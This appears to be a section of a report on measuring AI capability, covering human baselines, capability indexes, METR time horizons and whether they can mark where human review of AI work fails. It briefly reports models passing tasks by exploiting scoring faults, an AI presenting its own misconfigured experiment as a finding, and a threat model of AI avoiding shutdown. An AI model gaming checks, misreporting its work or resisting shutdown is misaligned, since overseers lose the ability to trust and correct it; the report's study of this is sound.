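All these comparisons depend on human baselines, which are measurements of how well specified people perform a task. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* shows how much the choice of people matters. It starts from a statistical method that combines many benchmark scores to place AI models on one scale, then adds groups of people to the scale as if they were models.

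| Group | Position on the scale | When leading models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people, such as online crowdworkers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Educated people from outside the field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

On a single scale, AI reached "human level" in 2022, 2024 or 2025, or hasn't reached it yet. Teams outperform individuals, and the lab put committees of experts at 2.97. The lab cautions that these dates concern closed-ended technical questions and don't mean that models can do experts' jobs.

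The ordering in the table looks sensible partly because the lab left out eight of its 38 benchmarks. People find those eight easy, but AI models used to do badly on them. When the lab included them, average people ranked above the experts. Researchers had mostly given the common-sense tests to average people and the hard science tests to people with more education, so the method ranked average people higher for beating AI on tests where AI was weak.

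Many of the human scores also rest on very little data. On the hardest questions in the MATH mathematics benchmark, one computer science PhD student represents all educated non-specialists, and one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist represents all top performers. The human score on a test of visual physics comes from three volunteers. The "expert" score of 89.8% on the MMLU exam is an estimate by the test's creators. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of experts scored 81.2% and another 69.7%, so a model that scored 75% could be above or below expert level, depending on the group.

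High percentiles are especially hard to measure. A random sample of 40 skilled people has only a 33% chance of including anyone from the top 1% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). Testing whether a system is Exceptional, as Morris and colleagues define it, would therefore take a far larger human sample than most benchmarks have.

People in different studies also have different time limits, tools and pay. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, Wei and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI. Under it, developers should report how many people took a test, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. Better reporting makes a weak baseline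 easier to spot, but developers still have to pay enough skilled people to take the test.

### A scale without fixed distances

Even with perfect baselines, nobody knows what a distance on such a scale means. The research group Epoch AI publishes a well-known example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results from many benchmarks in one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

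score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *B*)))

where *A* is the model's ability, *B* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results.

Take a benchmark with *B* = 0 and *s* = 1. Three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 should score 50%, 73% and 88%. The third model seems to be as far ahead of the second as the second is ahead of the first. But one could just as well define ability as *x* = e^*A* and difficulty as *y* = e^*B*, and the formula for this benchmark would become

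score = *x* / (*x* + *y*)

The three models now have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and their predicted scores are still 50%, 73% and 88%, but the second improvement is now 2.7 times as large as the first. No benchmark result could show which version is right, because both always predict the same scores.

Exam scores have the same problem. A student who gets 60% isn't necessarily one and a half times as good at mathematics as one who gets 40%. Elo ratings are better in one respect, since a 400-point gap always means the same odds of winning, but the odds in one contest don't measure ability at anything else. Time horizons are measured in human working time, which at least has a plain meaning.

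The oversight threshold is still meaningful despite this objection, because both versions of the scale put the models in the same order. If overseers start missing too many errors between the second model and the third, that is true on either version. But claims that a system is "halfway" to the threshold, or that the catch rate will fall steadily as capability rises, depend on an arbitrary choice of units for capability. Developers could avoid this choice by tracking how much the catch rate changes from one model or month to the next.

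A single index can also hide differences in what models are good at. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 to Fable's 167 on the software engineering version. The overall ranking depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes in the average.

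### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also compared models with its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

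The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

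One of Astra's mistakes shows why this matters for oversight. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion might have believed it, but someone who knew how to set up such an experiment would check the limit.

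Epoch AI tested six newer models in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met its employee standard on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, so even the highest scores on the index didn't mean that a model could do an employee's work.

The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI had dropped a basic charting task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the absence of passes partly reflects which tasks were left. All the tasks come from one small research organisation. Still, the study measured whether an experienced person would accept the work, which benchmarks mostly leave out.

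### Is human level the wrong marker for danger?

The main argument against using human-level performance as a marker for danger is that a harmful act requires only particular abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can design and produce a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out a complex cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra, for example, in its "Critical" category for hacking, yet the model met only 65% of Epoch AI's requirements for ordinary office work. It also designs poor experiments, but that would not make its hacking any less harmful.

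A system can also make up for a missing human skill with a strength that people don't have. Go programs became better than the best people while still having a basic blind spot that an amateur could exploit once researchers had found it. The programs were strong enough in other parts of the game to win anyway. An AI system's lack of a human ability is therefore reassuring only if the system would need that ability to cause harm. And some superhuman systems, such as Stockfish, are harmless because they can only play a game.

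Morris and colleagues expect extreme risks to emerge mainly at their Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system could outperform its operators at a broad range of tasks and might deceive them. But they also note that the order in which a system gains its abilities matters. A system that learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns to reason well about ethics could be dangerous. Two systems at the same level could therefore pose quite different risks.

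The best reply is that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Testers who check only for hacking and pathogens could miss a danger they hadn't thought of. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, so a rise in general ability is some evidence of a rise in abilities that nobody has tested. A given level of general ability can therefore serve as a warning even if it isn't itself dangerous.

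This is a good reason to test a model more widely when its general score rises, but it doesn't help much with locating a threshold. If "human level" means matching people at everything, it is a very late warning, because a jagged system gets there only when its weakest ability catches up, and by then its strongest abilities may have been far beyond people for years. If it means matching people at most things, somebody has to decide which things to leave out, and the dangerous ability may be among them.

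### What overseers can judge in each kind of work

The more basic difficulty for oversight is that all these definitions compare how well people and AI do a task, but the oversight threshold depends on how well people can judge the result. The invented figures below describe one AI system with uneven abilities and one team of overseers, who need to catch 75% of serious errors in each kind of work.

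| Kind of work | The system compared with professionals | Errors caught | Does oversight work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Far better | 99% | Yes |
| Graphic design | Worse | 95% | Yes |
| Code without tests | About equal | 55% | No |
| Research plans | Worse | 60% | No |

The system's skill at a task doesn't show whether oversight works there. The overseers do best where the system is far beyond them, because they can rely on a proof checker for most of the judging. They fail at judging research plans, even though they could write better ones themselves, perhaps because they have only a few minutes to read each plan.

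Averaging across the four kinds of work wouldn't help either. If each kind contains the same number of errors, the overseers catch 77% overall, which is above the required 75%, yet they fall below 75% on two of the four. If the company started using the system mainly for code, the average would fall towards 55% even though neither the system nor the overseers had changed.

A developer who wanted to locate the threshold would therefore have to measure the catch rate separately for each important kind of work, with the overseers and tools it uses in practice. Epoch AI's study comes closer to this than most because experienced people examined real work. But its graders could take marks off only for the faults they noticed, so the scores don't measure how much the graders missed.

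## What do time horizons measure, and how accurately?

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI agents can do. METR's chart of horizons against model release dates is among the best-known evidence that AI is improving quickly.

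### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which typically takes at least one to two weeks for each model:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task as fast as they can, and records how long the successful ones take. Most have a background in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average.
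2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. AI models and keyword searches flag attempts that may have passed by cheating. People check these attempts and rescore them if necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of a task's human time.
5. The horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

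METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts the task as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2). Failed attempts don't count, so if two more people gave up after six hours, it would still be a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

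The curve has the formula

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

where *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the model's chance of success. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *q*:

horizon = 2^((α − log(*q* / (1 − *q*))) / β)

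At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is simply 2^(α/β).

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. These two points determine the curve, with β about 0.565 and α about 4.01, so GPT-5's odds of success fall by about 43% each time a task doubles in length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares GPT-5's two horizons with those of earlier models.

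| Human time | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so its horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For a 99% success rate, GPT-5's horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

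A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks fell into which group could rely on the model much more than the average suggests, but the time horizon doesn't provide that information.

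### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours. An agent can also run for days without having a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Its idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

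The human times also come from people who have never seen the project before, working on self-contained tasks. Suppose a new hire needs eight hours to fix a fault, six of them spent learning how the program works. A colleague who knows the program might fix it in two. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only what an experienced employee does in two hours. METR says its times probably overestimate how long professionals would take in their own jobs.

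The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't apply to all intellectual work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points. Even within software, the tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they have clear instructions and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of only running automatic tests.

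### The record since 2025

METR introduced the method in a March 2025 paper covering models released since 2019. The longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, or grown roughly 3.3-fold each year.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the original 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31. The following table shows how the new tasks changed the estimated time horizons of some well-known models.

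| Model | 50% horizon in minutes, original tasks | 50% horizon in minutes, new tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its set of tasks, although the model was the same. Estimates mostly fell for weaker models and rose for stronger ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Horizons that double every 131 days grow about sevenfold in a year, while those that double every 89 days grow about seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty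 from the old ones, and acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January figures, points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. This suggests that the faster trend in METR's software tasks does not only reflect the effort that AI companies put into coding. The post attributes much of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly.

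In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her forecast was outdated within weeks, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, a model with a horizon of about five hours. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

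METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 also showed a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Its first figures, in February, were 14 and a half hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%, a ratio of about 14 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 for GPT-5. METR lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours in March after correcting a modelling mistake. One reader of the LessWrong post found the wider gap surprising because the two horizons had previously risen together. Where failures are serious or hard to detect, the 80% figure is more informative than the more widely reported 50% figure.

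### Why long horizons are so uncertain

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is 12.5 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The range was wide because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the set that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

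In its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, METR described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

An invented example shows why estimates become so unstable near the length of the longest tasks. Suppose a task set's ten longest tasks each take people about 16 hours. To keep the calculation simple, the example ignores shorter tasks and assumes that the model's success falls with task length at the same rate as GPT-5's (β = 0.565).

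| 16-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 45 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 88 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 237 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No upper limit |

Solving a sixth task adds ten hours to the horizon, but solving a ninth adds 149 hours. The 88-hour estimate comes entirely from extending the curve to lengths that METR hasn't tested, since no task in the set takes anywhere near that long.

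Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure accurately. A model can pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, for instance by finding the expected answer in a file. Suppose the model passes eight of the ten tasks, two of them by cheating. If METR counts those two as successes, the horizon is 88 hours. If it counts them as failures, the model has solved six of ten and the horizon is 26 hours. If it drops them, the model has solved six of eight and the horizon is 62 hours.

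Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Dropping the tasks avoids having to guess, but models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, which would leave a set of tasks that is too easy. METR has people review suspicious runs, and when it built Time Horizon 1.1 it removed or changed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. For a model near the top of the range, though, two disputed attempts can affect the estimated time horizon more than all its attempts at the shorter tasks.

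The software around the model has a smaller effect. METR changed its testing system in 2026 and compared five models on the original tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. All the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals.

### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's human time as if it were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters by allowing for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks nobody completed.

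The horizons are fairly sensitive to errors in the human times. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Failures usually mean the task is harder than the successful times suggest, so leaving them out makes tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds. Such an error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting other sources of error.

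The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow. If one model has a horizon of two hours and a later one has four, multiplying both by 2.3 gives 4.6 and 9.2 hours, which is still one doubling.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Such an error could plausibly arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and asked METR for the data. Suppose METR's horizons rise from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the later horizon should be 16 hours at the slower group's pace. That makes four doublings, or one every three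 months.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

Accurate timings wouldn't help if human time poorly predicted how difficult a task is for AI. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and success from the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks.

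They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing for estimating how hard each exam question is, and how able each student is, from which students got which questions right. They applied it to AI models' successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty without using data on how long the task takes people. Comparing those estimates with the human times shows whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

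Tasks that take humans longer are generally harder for AI models, but difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model that could do a typical three-minute task was therefore close to being able to do a 30-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

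This mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, whose horizons fell within the flat stretch. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new method changed the estimates substantially, and some moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, the new method also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it more accurately than a METR-style curve did, though for most individual models the improvement was too small to be sure of.

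Their method also gives each model an overall ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, leaving only 0.4% of the variation unexplained. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how able the models are on its tasks, even for models whose horizons are wrong when read literally as minutes of human work.

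They also found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model on one task were all successes or all failures. If a METR-style curve were right and the attempts were independent, about 60% would have been. Six attempts at a task therefore provide much less than six times as much information as one, and METR can't make up for a shortage of long tasks by repeating the ones it has.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with human time beyond about 30 hours, the limit of the tasks they analysed. Difficulty could level off again, in which case a modest improvement in models might raise horizons from a day to a month. Or it could rise steeply, and horizons would seem to stall while models were still getting better. The relationship between human time and difficulty is also weaker outside METR's software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding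 that human time poorly predicted AI success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

They deliberately leave aside whether METR's tasks represent real work. That question became more pressing as time horizons grew, because companies and forecasters began using them to estimate when AI could take over research.

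### Tasks that require judgement

On 20 November 2026 METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

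In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved on these tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Oddly, a model could reach the bar without producing a single useful design, perhaps because the bar measures basic competence while "useful" means something METR would actually run. Verbal ratings like these measure progress much less precisely than a doubling time does.

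METR can't easily turn such results into a horizon. Its method requires every attempt to be scored as a clear success or failure, and people who score philosophical arguments may disagree about the right answer. Collecting expert opinions on hundreds of attempts would also take far more time than running a scoring program. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has been sceptical of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tasks but said much more work is needed.

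Reinforcement learning and METR's scoring both work best on tasks where a program can check the result. Companies therefore train models hardest on the kind of work that METR's original tasks contain. A rising horizon shows real improvement at that work, but the improvement may carry over only partly to choosing a research direction or deciding which of two results to believe.

Time horizons can also underestimate what agents can do. Cotra notes that agents have managed some very well-specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than a horizon of about 12 hours would suggest. A compiler takes a long time to write, but success is precisely defined, and an agent can keep testing its work and fixing what fails. A horizon can therefore be far too low for one project and far too high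 for another of the same length.

### Real work inside AI companies

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed, without help, the research tasks employees gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

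These results are well below what METR's tasks would suggest. METR's curve for GPT-5 gives a 44% chance of success on a three-hour task. OpenAI's agents in October 2026 were therefore doing about as well on real three-hour tasks as GPT-5 had done on METR's three-hour tasks in August 2025. Part of the difference could come from how task length is measured. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a two-hour task there might count as a much longer one at METR, where people start without that knowledge.

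The pace of improvement looks more similar. From March to October, the odds of success on these tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85. Using GPT-5's β, that is equivalent to the horizon doubling about once every 3.8 months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The comparison is rough because the β for real work is probably different, and employees may have given the agents harder tasks as they learned to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

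Naam (2026) is more critical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which examines 80% horizons. METR hasn't published horizons for all the newest models, so he used a conversion that predicts them from Epoch Capabilities Index scores. For comparable models, the predicted 80% horizons were 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* projected horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

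Naam also compared the internal data with the best model available on 1 September. The conversion gave that model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes). He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

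These ratios compare real work with an extrapolation beyond the range in which METR trusted its own tasks, so they don't show that METR's measurements were wrong. They also depend heavily on which model is used for the comparison. OpenAI's ratio rises from 33 to 133 when Naam uses the best available model instead of a comparable one. The lower figure is a fairer test of whether benchmark results carry over to real work.

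Naam has added responses to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the conversion. This worry is reasonable because the relationship between the index and METR's horizons could change for models better than those used to estimate it. Measuring horizons directly would be better, but there are too few long tasks to do this well for the strongest models.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam used. He says Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, and criticises the company for making METR redact the most important evidence from a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If Anthropic's agents are much better, the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google understate what the best models can do. But a lead by Anthropic wouldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41 if each ratio compares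 how one company's own models perform on benchmarks and at work.

The third objection is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. An employee might ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or leave out a password it needs. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but a company's real work will always include some. These tasks lower the 80% horizon proportionally much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, and the agent follows GPT-5's curve on the rest. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85). Its 80% horizon drops from 25 minutes to less than 5, while its 50% horizon drops from 137 minutes to 88.

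On those assumptions, impossible tasks could shorten the internal 80% horizons by a factor of about 5.5, leaving a sixfold gap unexplained out of the original 33-fold gap. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. OpenAI could measure this effect by asking its researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed.

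## Could a time horizon mark the point where oversight fails?

Even a rough time horizon would be useful if oversight reliably failed once AI systems could complete tasks of a certain length. Most people would find a rule such as "don't rely on ordinary review beyond a 40-hour horizon" easier to understand than a score of 166 on a capability index, because they already plan their work in hours and weeks. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so developers could estimate when their models would reach the limit and prepare for it.

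A better argument for such a rule is that longer horizons change how people use AI. A programmer whose agent can only manage ten-minute tasks sees its work every few minutes. If the agent can manage a two-week task, the programmer may hand over all of it and look only at the result. By then the agent may have made hundreds of decisions that nobody saw, and an early mistake can affect everything built on it. The horizon affects how much work people are willing to hand over at once, though it isn't the time an agent spends working alone.

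The rule would work only if longer tasks were also harder to check, and harder by a predictable amount.

### From one-second AGI to one-year AGI

The idea of rating AI by human working time is older than METR's chart. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do them. He gives examples for each length of time:

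| Time *t* | Some tasks at which the system must beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Running experiments, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | Supervising large projects, writing an operating system |
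| 1 year | Almost everything |

In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. His standard, beating most experts at most kinds of work, is much stricter than METR's. GPT-5's 50% horizon of over two hours meant that it succeeded half the time on software tasks of that length.

The table includes reviewing papers and supervising projects, so Ngo's scale also applies to AI systems that do the overseeing. He expects the first 100*t*-AGI to be far better than any person at tasks that take only time *t*. If checking a piece of work takes a hundredth as long as doing it, a system that matched experts at the work would be far better than people at checking it. This would help overseers who have an AI reviewer they can trust. But the argument assumes that checking is like any other task of the same length,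 and the models that did little better than chance at judging safety proposals are a reason to doubt that.

Ngo extends the definition to groups. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats all 8 billion people working together for a year. Overseers often work in teams, and a system that outperforms each reviewer individually may not outperform the team.

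One reader objected that human speed can depend on years of preparation. The physicist Ed Witten could answer many questions about string theory in a second, but only because he has spent decades on the subject. Similarly, an engineer reviewing a system may spot a fault in a minute because she has worked on it for ten years, and timing her review would not show how much it depended on that experience. The same check could take her replacement a week.

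The reader also compared two tasks that might each take a person a month: summarising a 10,000-page book, and designing a new kind of lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The reader expected AI to manage the summary fairly soon but never the lidar design, at least without new algorithms. Ngo replied that one-month tasks needn't all become possible at once, but that he expected them to become possible closer together than people would otherwise think. Even if he is right, the tasks could differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

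### Warning levels stated in hours

Anthropic used a threshold of this kind in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding its models. Anthropic was concerned about models that could do AI research on their own. This is difficult to test directly, so the company chose an easier checkpoint: whether a model could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help. If it couldn't, Anthropic would treat that as enough to rule out the more dangerous ability. A model that passed might still lack that ability, but Anthropic could no longer use this checkpoint to rule it out.

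Claude models soon reached that range. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. But METR's first estimate of the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was just over an hour, so the model was past the range at a 50% success rate but short of it at 80%. The phrase "a wide range" doesn't specify which success rate to use.

By then Anthropic needed other evidence. It introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had revised it three times by the end of May. In its February risk report, the company argued that the danger from automated research was low, based partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. The survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions, and METR's own research had found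 that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

METR has used time horizons in its own risk assessments. In November 2025, it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and asked how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months. The two dangers it considered were AI that made AI researchers more than ten times faster and AI that could acquire resources and keep itself running while avoiding shutdown.

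To get a pessimistic forecast, METR repeatedly resampled its data to produce many plausible growth rates and starting points. It moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI had used an equally good model internally before releasing this one. For each future date, it then took a value higher than 97.5% of the projections, which gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Other reasonable methods mostly gave horizons below 20 hours, which METR still considered too low for either danger.

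METR considered the 20-hour figure safe, but didn't name a level that would be dangerous. It based this judgment partly on the length of the tasks, but it also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, and it had found that agents did worse in messy real situations than in its tests. For example, agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

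Time horizons reached the forecast range quickly. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was already above the forecast's worst case for April, and the corrected figure was only slightly below it. The comparison isn't exact, because the forecast covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since changed its tasks. METR also couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a model could have passed the 20-hour level undetected.

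### How long checking takes

Neither threshold was based on how well people could check the models' work. To connect a horizon to oversight, suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, and a reviewer needs *k* × *h* hours to catch the required share of serious errors, *r*. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, *k* is 0.1. If the reviewer couldn't catch that share however long they spent, *k* has no finite value, and adding similar reviewers won't help.

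If 20 agents each finish one 80-hour task and *k* is 0.1, each task needs 8 hours of checking. Checking them all takes 160 hours, or four people working full time for a week. A company with only two reviewers could properly check only half of the tasks in that week, however well the reviewers understand the work.

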